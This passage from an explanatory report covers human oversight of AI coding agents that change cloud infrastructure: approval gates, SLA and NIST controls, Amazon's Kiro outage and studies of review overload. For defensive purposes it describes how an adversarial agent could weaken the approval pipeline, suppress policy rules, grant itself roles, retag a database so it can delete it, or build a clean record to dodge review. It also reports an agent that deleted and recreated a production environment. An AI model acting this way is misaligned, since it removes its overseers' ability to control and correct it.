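More rules won't settle questions of purpose. A program can distinguish read access from administrator's rights, but it can't determine whether the order page should read customers' addresses. A rule also can't determine whether a database is worth keeping, because the plan doesn't include the data in it. Rules that check one plan at a time also miss harm that an agent spreads over several changes.

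A rule against deleting databases needs a way to make exceptions, because the organization will eventually want to delete one. Some popular checking tools let the author of a file switch off a rule by writing a comment beside the relevant line. This is convenient for a careful engineer, but an agent trying to get its change through can write the comment too. A person should grant each exception, and it should cover only one named database and one plan.

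A rule in the pipeline checks only changes that go through the pipeline. To stop an agent from deleting the database with a direct command, the shop would also need the cloud provider's own rules, which are cruder.

### Changes to the gate itself

Suppose an engineer asks the agent to speed up the shop's pipeline. The pipeline's steps are in a file in the same repository as everything else. The agent finds that most changes spend hours waiting for approval, so it edits the file to require approval only for changes labelled "high risk". The edit is three lines long and passes every test, and Terraform reports "No changes" because no server or database is affected. If a reviewer approves the edit, the agent can from then on apply any change that it doesn't label as high risk without approval.

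Changes like this need the strictest approval rules because they remove a check from every later change. If the agent opens the order database to the internet, staff can find and remove the bad rule, but if it weakens the approval step, the damage can extend to everything the pipeline's apply identity can reach. After undoing the edit, the shop would still have to inspect everything the pipeline had applied in the meantime, including any new account or credential that would let the agent back in. An adversarial agent has a strong reason to aim for such a change, since it would have to deceive a reviewer only once.

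The edit may even take effect before anyone approves it. Some hosting services run the version of the pipeline file contained in the pull request so that engineers can test changes to the pipeline. The agent could write a version that applies its changes immediately, then open a pull request to run it. This works only if the pipeline can get the apply credential for an unapproved branch. The main reason to have the cloud provider check the branch is to prevent this.

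Changes to the agent's own permissions can be hard to recognise. A reviewer would probably notice a line that gave administrator rights to an account called "agent". But an agent that may create servers and assign roles to them can create a server with a powerful role and run its commands from there. An agent that may edit the list of accounts allowed to use a role can add itself. Being able to grant permissions is close to having all of them, so reviewers have to treat any change to identities and roles as a possible change to the agent's own permissions.

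The gate therefore includes the branch settings, the list of file owners, the pipeline's steps, the policy rules and their exceptions, the roles, the logging settings and the emergency procedure. The shop could keep all of these in a separate repository that the agent can't write to. The agent can file a written suggestion, for example to speed up the pipeline, and a person can decide whether to make the edit.

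Keeping these settings in a separate repository isn't enough if the ordinary pipeline can still change them. An agent could define a new role in an ordinary database file, where a hurried reviewer might miss it. The ordinary apply identity should therefore have no permission to alter roles, logs or approval settings. The shop would change those through another identity, available only after two people who didn't request the change have approved it. This would be slow, but such changes are rare enough for the delay to be acceptable. The section "Deciding which changes a person must read" covers how to sort the other changes.

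In the discussion reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation of Duties*, NIST also recommends that security staff who administer access control not administer audit functions. Someone who loosened the agent's permissions could not then erase the record of having done so. Lapses also leave a trace under SLSA, because if someone switches off a control and a revision reaches the branch before it is restored, the company can no longer claim to have enforced the control continuously and has to restart the claim from a later revision.

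Josh Epstein of Coder, which sells development environments, similarly argues that governance has to sit in a layer that agents can't touch, because AI-written code is outpacing companies' reviews (reported in Anthony, 2026, *Agentic coding needs governance below the model, Coder says*). Coder has a commercial interest in this view, but the pipeline example supports it.

Someone has to be able to change even the strictest gate. At most companies, a few administrators can do this because they control the cloud provider's master account. SLSA defines an administrator as a human, which matters because changes made from that account need no further approval. An agent that could log in to it could bypass all the safeguards described so far.

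### Why launching an agent and approving its work is one person's decision

Suppose the shop's engineer launches the agent, the agent opens a pull request from its own account, and the engineer approves it. GitHub's ban on self-approval doesn't apply because the author and approver are different accounts, even though only one person has taken part.

SLSA's highest source level, Level 4, requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected branch. It defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. The two can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. An AI agent doesn't qualify, so a change it uploads needs approval from both the engineer and a second trusted person.

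The engineer's review still has some value, because they didn't write the change and may well notice that the agent has encrypted the database without being asked. But they are checking the agent's work against their own request, which nobody else reviews. An engineer who wrongly believes that the order page needs permission to delete orders will ask for that permission, see it in the plan and approve it. A dishonest engineer could have the agent write a change that exposes customer data, and then approve it. According to the NIST discussion reproduced by Open Security Architecture, separation of duties reduces the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". Without that separation, an engineer can approve a harmful change by their own agent without anyone else's help.

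Giving agents their own accounts makes their work easier to attribute, but it can also let engineers approve changes made by agents they launched. GitHub prevents this when an agent works under the engineer's account, because it treats the engineer as the author. To prevent it when the agent has a separate account, the organization has to record who launched the agent and require approval from someone else.

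Review by another agent doesn't meet the requirement either. The agent may find mistakes, and the shop can let it comment on a change or block it. SLSA similarly lets people without approval rights review a change but not approve it.

SLSA lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from two-party review when it merges changes. One of its examples is Dependabot, a program that updates software packages. A trusted robot must act in explicitly defined contexts and be set up so that no one can unilaterally influence its identity or codebase. A general-purpose agent is a poor fit, because one engineer can steer it with a sentence, and perhaps so can a stranger who plants instructions in a document it reads. Neither of them changes the agent's codebase, so a company could argue that its agent qualifies. But that reading would defeat the purpose of the rule, because one person could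 then decide what reaches the protected branch.

### What NIST's controls require

SLSA's source requirements end when a change is added to a branch, while NIST's controls also cover what happens to the running system. Organisations choose controls from NIST's catalogue according to their needs, but FedRAMP requires some of them for cloud services that the US government uses. Of the three FedRAMP classes shown here, Class D requires the most controls and Class B the fewest.

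| NIST control | What it requires | FedRAMP classes that include it |
|---|---|---|
| CM-3, change control | Review proposed changes, approve or reject them, and keep records | C and D |
| CM-3(1), automated prohibition | Block changes automatically until the approvals arrive | D |
| CM-5, access restrictions | Define and enforce who can make changes | B, C and D |
| CM-5(4), dual authorization | Require two people to authorise chosen changes | None |
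| CM-5(5), production privileges | Limit and re-examine permissions to change live systems | C and D |
| AC-5, separation of duties | Identify duties to divide, and set access to match | C and D |
| AC-6, least privilege | Allow only the access that assigned tasks need | C and D |
| AC-3(10), audited override | Let defined roles bypass access controls, on record | None |

Several of these controls apply to agents as written. FedRAMP applies least privilege to users "or processes acting on behalf of users", a phrase that describes an agent well. Organisations permit only qualified and authorised individuals to access systems to initiate changes, according to the discussion of CM-5 reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *CM-05 Access Restrictions for Change*. An agent that holds its own production credentials and decides when to use them is hard to reconcile with this restriction.

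Dual authorization comes closest to the gate the shop needs for its most sensitive settings. Under NIST's discussion, reproduced in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, two qualified individuals must approve and implement such changes. They need enough expertise to judge whether a change correctly implements what the organisation approved, and they are accountable for the change. NIST also suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, which would prevent two engineers from getting into the habit of approving changes by each other's agents.

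No FedRAMP class includes dual authorization, so a cloud service can meet the requirements of even the strictest class without requiring two people to authorise any change to its live systems. NIST's controls also leave many details to the organisation. Under CM-3, for example, the organisation decides which types of change need review. A company could exempt its AI agents' routine changes from review and still truthfully report that it follows the control.

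### The Kiro interruption at Amazon

In December 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, lost access to one service after an engineer used Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. The Financial Times and Amazon published conflicting accounts of the outage in February 2026.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper about a 13-hour interruption. They said it began when engineers let Kiro make certain changes and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, although such changes normally required it. Amazon employees also told the newspaper about another outage involving an AI tool,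 and a senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

In a rebuttal, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It said the disruption was limited to one service, Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that it had received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the other event happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the disagreement over that event is at least partly about which division it belonged to.

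TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment. The public evidence for the deletion therefore comes from the newspaper's anonymous sources.

The two accounts are compatible on the safeguards. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". If Kiro worked with that engineer's permissions, as the Financial Times reported, Kiro had the excess permissions too. Amazon is right that a person could have caused the same interruption by hand, but an agent with its own identity and narrow permissions could not have used the engineer's role.

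Amazon also pointed out that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action. That authorisation comes from the person using Kiro, so nobody else has to approve the action. Amazon seems to have accepted that something was missing, because it added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

The wording of that safeguard allows two different practices. Colleagues might review each change before it reaches production, or they might review only whether an engineer should have access, and the engineer's agent could then make any number of changes. The Stack noted that Amazon didn't specify who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered an agent's access.

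### The dispute over senior sign-off

In March 2026 Amazon again disputed reports about AI and outages, this time on its retail website. The Financial Times quoted an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, admitting that the site's availability had "not been good recently". A briefing described a "trend of incidents" linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes", among other factors. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off on all AI-assisted changes.

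Amazon told Fortune that it did not require this sign-off (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). In its own statement, the company said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It said that none of the incidents had involved AI-written code and that only one had involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

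Other reports described internal documents that are hard to reconcile with Amazon's account of the causes. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, writes that the Financial Times had seen two versions of a document for the meeting about the outages, and that someone had deleted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" before the meeting. The reference shows that somebody at Amazon had suspected a link to AI, but it's unclear whether it was deleted because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

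Business Insider found a broader policy in internal documents, according to NDTV. For 90 days, engineers would need two people to review their work before changing about 335 of the systems that matter most to shoppers, and would have to use an internal tool for documentation and approval. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". If the report is accurate, Amazon's denial could still be literally true, because the policy would apply to any engineer changing these systems, whether or not they used AI tools.

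The broader rule is also the better design because it depends on which system a change touches, not on whether AI was involved. To enforce a sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes, Amazon would have to know which changes were AI-assisted, and would often have to rely on engineers to say so. Such a rule might also have missed the wiki incident, because an engineer who reads an AI tool's advice and then makes the change by hand may not consider it AI-assisted.

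Even that rule works only if nobody can bypass it. According to the internal documents described by NDTV, a production change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process caused the outage of 5 March and the loss of 6.3 million orders.

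## Checking whether reviewers can keep up with AI-written changes

The shop can require a colleague to approve every change, but that doesn't ensure the colleague has time to read it. A simple calculation shows how quickly reviewers can run out of time, and several studies from 2026 measured how they responded when agents began to write more of the changes. Only one study concerns infrastructure, while the others cover software in general, where a bad change is often easier to undo.

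### An illustrative capacity calculation

Suppose the shop's engineers write 40 infrastructure changes a week, each 71 lines long, and a reviewer reads 300 lines an hour. Reading everything takes 40 × 71 ÷ 300, or about 9.5 hours a week. If agents then write 120 changes a week at 302 lines each, reading them takes 120 × 302 ÷ 300, or about 121 hours a week, which is full-time work for three people.

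The two lengths are medians from *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, one for human pull requests and one for agent work submitted under a developer's name. The other numbers are invented. The calculation assumes reviewers read every line once at a steady speed and every change is as long as the median. In practice, a few very long changes would add hours, reading the plans would add more time, and skimming boilerplate would save some.

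The length of the changes matters more than their number here. Reviewers would need about 28 hours if the agents' 120 changes were only 71 lines long, and about 40 hours if the agents wrote just 40 changes that were still 302 lines long. Splitting one long change into four short ones would save no review time, though, because reviewers would still have the same lines to read.

Reviewers would have to read slightly more than one line a second to fit the agents' changes into the original 9.5 hours. The shop could add reviewers instead, but *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites earlier research in which developers wanted to spend only about 7% of their time reviewing code, or 2.8 hours of a 40-hour week. At that rate, the shop would need 44 engineers to review the agents' changes, compared with four for the human changes.

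### Growing volumes and queues

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes merged by people were 106% longer than a year earlier, measured in significant lines, and that each developer produced 51% more changes a month. Together, these increases imply about three times as many lines per developer. The paper attributes over 80% of the increase in the number of changes to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, although the paper doesn't say by how much, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

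Finished changes piled up at Meta, so reviewers there were not approving everything on arrival. The argument against delegation rests on the opposite assumption, that a company won't let changes pile up, so reviewers end up approving them as fast as they arrive. But a backlog is weak evidence of careful reading, since a reviewer can ignore a change for three days and then approve it after only a glance.

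Meta responded by letting some changes merge without human review. Its system, RADAR, excludes certain files and sources, predicts how likely each remaining change is to cause an incident, and has an AI model read the code. RADAR can then merge any change that passes every check. Changes from agents must first wait for a set period, and RADAR can merge them if nobody rejects them in that time.

By the time the researchers wrote their paper, RADAR had reviewed about 535,000 changes and merged about 331,000. Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the rate of production incidents was a fiftieth as high. These comparisons favor RADAR because it selects changes that look safe, which would probably cause little trouble even without review. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison isn't random. They also report that RADAR reduced the median time to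 close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible. Houck takes it to mean 3.3 times faster.

The growth in infrastructure work is easier to see in public repositories. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* covers 349,156 infrastructure pull requests from 49,241 GitHub repositories. The monthly number rose from about 12,700 in January 2025 to 35,400 in May 2026. Over the same period, pull requests with traces of an agent rose from fewer than 100 a month to 8,057, more than a fifth of the final month's total. The true share is probably higher, because some agents leave no trace. The median agent pull request also changed seven or eight files, compared with four for a human one, so reviewers had more files to check as well as more lines to read.

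### Human review at a company that tripled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what reviewers did at a mid-sized business-software company, using 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The company put no limit on their use of AI tools. By April 2026, it labelled about 90% of new pull requests as AI-written.

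The study separates substantive reviews, in which a person writes at least one comment, from silent approvals, in which a person approves without commenting.

| Measure | Before the surge | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a substantive review | 39% | 21% |
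| Pull requests with only a silent approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company now handled 310 pull requests for every 100 it had handled before, so the absolute numbers changed differently from the percentages. On that scale, the number with a substantive review rose from 39 to about 65, so reviewers as a group commented on more changes than before. Silent approvals rose from 50 to about 155, and pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

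The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the surge, but silently approved roughly twice as many after it. A person could read far more than three a month, and these pull requests were much shorter than the ones in the capacity calculation, with a median of 66 lines for AI-written work after the target was announced. Reviewers may therefore have had time to review more closely but been unwilling to. The company's target was for merged pull requests, and time spent reviewing a colleague's change did not count toward it.

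Careful review also became slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with a substantive review took at least about 63 hours from first edit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell. The company became faster overall by sending a smaller share of its changes through careful review. Late in the study, it began to use AI review and automatic approval for some changes.

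When management exempts certain changes from human review, it gives up control over them openly, and the record shows that nobody approved them. At least part of the fall from 89% to 68% comes from such exemptions. A reviewer who approves a change without reading it also gives up control, but the record wrongly shows that a person judged the change acceptable. Any rubber-stamping of this sort would be among the silent approvals.

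The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI, so other companies may see smaller effects. He et al. also describe the review trends without estimating AI's contribution to them, and a new approval policy could have produced some of the same numbers.

### What an approval without a comment shows

A single approval without comments is almost no evidence of careful review, since careful and careless reviewers can both leave one. A comment doesn't prove careful reading either. If the shop's reviewer asked the agent to choose a clearer name for the network rule but missed that the plan would destroy the order database, He and colleagues would still count the review as substantive.

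A rise in silent approvals is more informative, but it could have several causes. It is unlikely that reviewers at the company had less to comment on because changes became simpler, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines and the number of new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Automated reviewers may have raised the obvious points first, which is harder to rule out because automated review spread just as human comments became rarer. The remaining explanation is that people read less carefully. The doubled load and the slow queue for careful review both fit this, but they don't rule out the influence of automated comments.

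*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, quotes an engineering manager who describes using AI to check whether reviewers "actually did the code review before or not". If the AI finds a glaring fault in a change that a reviewer approved without comment, the manager has a reason to ask questions, but if it finds nothing, the manager still doesn't know whether the reviewer read the change. Planting faults is a clearer test, which the section "Testing whether people are still in charge" covers.

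### Who reviews agents' work in public projects

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. Of these pull requests, 61% had no recorded review, and people visibly took part in the review of only 16%.

The 61% is high because many of the agents' pull requests were in repositories where recorded review was rare, so it doesn't by itself show that maintainers (the people who run a project) let agents' work through unread. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found that 29% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, against 35% of the human ones. People took part in the review of 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. In the remaining repositories, about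 74% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review.

The larger difference in the shared repositories was in who did the reviewing. Among reviewed pull requests, 8% of those written by agents had only human reviewers, compared with 25% of those written by humans. Agents did the reviewing with no visible help from a person for 58% of the agent-written pull requests and 53% of the human-written ones.

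About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of comments on human work. A reviewer who gives such an instruction does exercise authority, since it changes what the agent does next, but the instruction doesn't show that the reviewer judged the rest of the change. A reviewer who gives enough instructions also becomes something like a co-author, and their approval then has the same weakness as an engineer's approval of work by an agent the engineer launched.

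Duma and colleagues classify every pull request without comments as unreviewed, because they couldn't tell when a maintainer had read a change without leaving a trace. An approval without comments therefore counts as no review in their study but as a human review at the company that He and colleagues studied, so the two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable. Duma and colleagues also didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the pull requests.

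### Reviewers who push back

The strongest evidence against widespread rubber-stamping comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026). The paper uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineering work, to compare companies before and after they adopted AI tools. Because companies adopted the tools at different times, the paper could separate the effect of adoption from general trends. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

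The 14 November 2026 version of *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) covers 720,542 engineers at 655 companies. The number of pull requests rose by 35.7% and the number of lines by 44%. The time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Once a reviewer had started, the review took 58.5% longer, and comments per change rose by 38.6%. Longer changes explain little of the increase in comments, since the growth in pull requests and lines implies that the average pull request grew by only about 6%.

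The longer review times alone are weak evidence, because a reviewer can start, leave for a meeting and finish the next day. The comments and revisions are better evidence, because someone who approves everything automatically has no reason to ask for changes. According to Woodruff, 79.1% of the companies had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing and commenting. Two days earlier, Woodruff had written that most teams using AI turn review into a rubber stamp, but he withdrew the claim after reading the paper.

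Woodruff still has two reservations. Companies that pay to analyse their engineering work may be more disciplined than most, and the paper has no data on production incidents. The average could also hide that some of the 655 companies stopped reading entirely while others read much more carefully.

Other studies found smaller signs of resistance. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. At the company with the AI target, He and colleagues found no such difference in rounds. They compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge, but were no less likely to receive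 a human review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, one interviewee tells colleagues to review what "the robot wrote" before asking anyone else to spend time on it.

Reviewers seem to have pushed back at most of Chen and Stratton's companies and to have thinned out their comments at He's. The amount of extra work may explain the difference:

| | Chen and Stratton, average across companies | He and colleagues, one company |
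|---|---|---|
| Increase in pull requests | 36% | 210% |
| Increase in review capacity | 43% more labour spent on review | 50% more people reviewing |
| Comments by reviewers | 39% more per change | Share of changes with any human comment fell from 39% to 21% |

The companies in Chen and Stratton's study shifted labour from writing code to reviewing it, and the labour spent on review grew slightly faster than the number of pull requests. At the company in He's study, the number of pull requests grew much faster than the number of reviewers. Perhaps reviewers can stay careful when volume rises moderately but not when it triples. Neither study tests this, and the companies differ in many other ways. If it is true, evidence of careful review at today's volumes does not guarantee careful review at next year's.

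Companies will also have a reason to hurry their reviewers. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton's model predicts a 58% rise in software output by 2031 if review stays at its current pace, and a 341% rise if review speeds up as much as coding. He points out that approvals arrive sooner both when reviewers have better tools and when they stop reading the changes, so a manager who tracks only approval time can't tell which has happened.

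Hiring is only a partial remedy. In Chen and Stratton's data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. Houck notes that engineers learn a system partly by reviewing changes to it. If the shop's engineers stop reading changes to the database, fewer people will soon know it well enough to review them.

### Accepted and refused infrastructure changes

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* is the one study of infrastructure. It examines which pull requests maintainers merged and why they closed the rest, but doesn't measure how carefully anyone reviewed them. It distinguishes disclosed agent work, which carries an agent's name or signature, from undisclosed work, which appears under a developer's name and shows the agent's involvement only in the history of individual edits.

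Maintainers merged 87.4% of undisclosed agent pull requests, 78.9% of human ones and 76.3% of disclosed agent ones. The rate for undisclosed work is high because that work appears in repositories that also merge more human pull requests (86.2%, compared with 75.6% elsewhere). Within the same repository, after adjusting for size and other factors, maintainers merged undisclosed agent work 4.0 percentage points less often than human work, and disclosed agent work 10.4 points less often. In a more carefully screened sample, the gaps were 2.1 and 8.4 points.

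These gaps suggest that maintainers don't accept everything an agent sends, but they don't measure how often maintainers refused the work. Among the agents' unmerged pull requests, 54% of the undisclosed ones and 75% of the disclosed ones had no stated reason for closure. Maintainers explicitly rejected only an estimated 2.8% of closed undisclosed agent pull requests, 6.4% of closed disclosed ones and 5.0% of closed human ones. The researchers' manual check contained only 19 such rejections, too few to establish a difference between the groups. The researchers also read 60 closed agent pull requests of the types that maintainers merged less often. They could find no reason for 27 of the closures, and in 12 cases another pull request had replaced the closed one. Only four closures explicitly concerned an agent having done the work.

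The gap in acceptance between undisclosed agent work and human work was also concentrated in software upgrades, tests and documentation. Maintainers accepted undisclosed agent work almost as readily as human work when it created, extended or modified infrastructure. Agents may have done these tasks as well as people, or maintainers may have paid equally little attention to agents' work and people's work.

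Disclosed work fared worse across nearly every type of change. Maintainers may look harder at a change when they see an agent's name on it, in which case labelling agents' work would help people keep authority over it. Developers may also check an agent's work more thoroughly before submitting it under their own names, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

The AI models that flagged destructive changes also flagged changes that broaden somebody's permissions. The researchers estimated that 14.2% of undisclosed agent pull requests broadened permissions, compared with 9.8% of human ones and 9.5% of disclosed agent ones. The difference between undisclosed agent and human pull requests may be due to chance, but even at the human rate, about one infrastructure change in ten gives somebody more access.

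From these results the researchers sorted types of change by how much attention agents' work seems to need:

| Suggested treatment | Types of change |
|---|---|
| Delegate | Changing settings; tentatively, fixes and formatting |
| Delegate with targeted review | Creating and extending infrastructure; tentatively, migrating, restructuring and removing it |
| Gather more evidence | Upgrades; tentatively, documentation and tests |

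A type of change qualifies for delegation if maintainers accept undisclosed agent work about as often as human work and few agent pull requests show a warning sign. It gets targeted review instead if at least 15% of agent pull requests broaden permissions or might destroy stored data, or if at least 5% introduce a wasteful or fragile pattern that the researchers checked for. The researchers chose these limits after seeing the results and call them exploratory.

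The table is a poor guide to individual changes. For example, turning on encryption for the shop's order database changes a setting, so it falls under "delegate", although it would destroy the database. By the researchers' own flags, an estimated 7.5% of agents' setting changes might destroy stored data and 10.4% broaden permissions. Acceptance is also an awkward criterion for checking whether reviewers still read the changes. If maintainers approved everything without looking, agents and people would have identical merge rates, and every type of change would pass that part of the test.

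### Why steady revert rates settle little

If overloaded reviewers were letting bad changes through, engineers might undo more of them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they provide little evidence about whether reviewers were reading the changes.

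He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so reverts became a smaller share of the total even though engineers were undoing more changes. That share also leaves out bad changes that engineers repair by merging a fix, which they often do. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. The researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones from AI-written code. They found that engineers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, but they regard this as only suggestive because they didn't know which files each change touched.

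Automated reviewers may also have caught the faults that people used to catch, in which case the software would be as good as before even though people decided less about it. The section "Deciding which changes a person must read" covers how far AI reviewers can be trusted to find faults.

Revert rates are even less informative for infrastructure, because engineers revert a change only after somebody notices that it went wrong. An order database open to the internet produces no errors, so the change that exposed it would count as a success until somebody noticed the exposure. A change that replaced the database would cause an obvious failure, but the shop might record a recovery from a backup instead of a revert.

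## Deciding which changes a person must read

Supporters of delegation mostly answer the overload problem by having people read only the changes that could do serious harm and leaving the rest to programs. Whether this works depends on how well the changes are sorted and who controls the sorting.

Many companies are bad at deciding which changes need close review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 people by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. In it, 68% of respondents said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny, and only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's blast radius. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

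### A sorting procedure

The shop could ask four questions about every change. A program should answer them from the plan, the file paths and the current permissions, because the agent's description of its own change may be wrong.

1. **Controls.** Does the change affect anything that limits, checks or records other changes? This includes the pipeline, the policy rules, the logs, the sorting rules and the standing instructions that agents read before they start work. If so, two people who didn't request the change must approve it.
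2. **Permissions.** Will any person, program or agent be able to do something that it couldn't do before? If so, the owner of the affected system or data must read the change.
3. **Reversibility.** If the change is wrong, could it destroy or expose something that the shop can't restore? If so, the owner must read it.
4. **Blast radius.** Could a mistake reach customers, or more systems than a fixed limit allows? If so, an engineer who didn't launch the agent must read it.

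The strictest answer wins, and "unknown" counts as "yes". If all four answers are "no", the change can merge after automated tests, policy checks and an AI review. Here is how five changes would fare:

| Proposed change | Deciding answer | Who must read it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the cost-centre tag on the web servers | "No" to all four | Nobody |
| Add two web servers | "No" to all four, within a daily limit | Nobody |
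| Let the order page's role read customers' addresses | New permission | Owner of the customer data |
| Split the address column in two and delete the old column | Possible permanent loss of data | Database engineer |
| Keep the database's access log for 30 days instead of a year | Weaker record of other changes | Two people who didn't request it |

The tag edit is safe only if nothing depends on the tag. Cloud providers let companies write access rules based on tags, so the shop might allow its agent to delete anything tagged "test". Changing the order database's tag from "production" to "test" would then let the agent delete it, even though the plan would show only a one-word edit. The sorting program therefore has to check whether any access rule uses the tag.

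Adding two servers is harmless once, but an agent could do it every hour. The limit has to apply to the total over a day, or an agent could avoid review by splitting a large change into small ones. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR, Meta's automatic merging system, has daily caps of between 10 and 2,000 changes for each type of automated job.

The database migration may not appear in Terraform's plan, since Terraform manages the database but usually not its columns. The program would have to recognise the migration script by its location. The shop could also ask the agent to split the work, adding the new columns and copying the data, then deleting the old column some weeks later. Only the deletion is hard to reverse, and the engineer can check the copied addresses before approving it.

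The logging change needs the strictest approval because it shortens log retention, and staff investigating a break-in might find that the relevant entries had expired. A system that only predicts outages would rate the change as safe, since shorter retention almost never causes one.

None of the questions is about whether an AI wrote the change. *Agentic Code Review*, by the engineer Addy Osmani, likewise advises sorting changes by risk rather than by author. Meta does consider a change's source. Before RADAR can merge an automated job's changes, the job needs 60 days without a production incident, few reverts and few rejections by people. A clean record is good evidence that a job is unlikely to make ordinary mistakes. But an adversarial agent could build a clean record by making harmless changes, so a good record shouldn't exempt a change from the first three questions.

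Sorting may also save less time than its supporters expect. In the earlier capacity calculation, agents wrote 120 changes a week, which took 121 hours to read. The study of infrastructure pull requests estimated that 14.2% of undisclosed agent changes broaden permissions. At that rate, a person would have to read 17 changes a week for permissions alone. If those changes were of typical length, reading them would take about 17 hours, compared with 9.5 hours for all the changes the shop's engineers used to write.

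The shop could reduce this load by having people approve a few standard roles once and letting agents assign those roles within set limits. Meta similarly vets fixed programs, whose edits can then merge without an AI or a person reviewing each one. This doesn't work for edits that a language model generates, because the model may produce something different each time.

### From no human review to review of everything

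Some companies want people to read no code at all. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, by Kaia Newman and colleagues, quotes an instruction that StrongDM, a maker of access-control software, gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The paper also cites OpenAI as having used agents to build software with little or no human involvement. Supporters of this approach see human review as the bottleneck that keeps AI from speeding up software development. Some researchers also argue that agents now inspect code better than people do.

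In *My Robot Army*, Bronsdon (2026) describes setting the task and its limits, having agents produce evidence that the work is correct, and having another model check that evidence. He then questions that model about exceptions and matters of judgment. He tells other developers that they are slowing their agents down by reading code, but makes an exception for "truly critical infrastructure".

People who work like this still make decisions, but earlier. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who ships about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reading code. Chen writes detailed plans before the agents start, and an automated gate checks the results. Osmani points out that Chen works alone and doesn't have an old system full of hidden problems.

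For infrastructure, people would have to anticipate every change they wanted to refuse, which is difficult. The shop's engineer asked for a network rule and a read permission, and probably wouldn't have thought to write "don't encrypt the database". If nobody had read the change and no rule had prohibited destroying databases, the agent's extra line would have gone through.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, and Debian, a volunteer project that produces an operating system, require human review of every pull request. Both cite security and the need for human responsibility, according to Newman and colleagues. A universal rule also prevents an agent from avoiding review by making a change look unimportant. The rule works for an organisation willing to let changes wait. Where managers won't accept delays, it may lead to the silent approvals that became so common at the company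 He and colleagues studied.

### How the Claude Code team reviews changes

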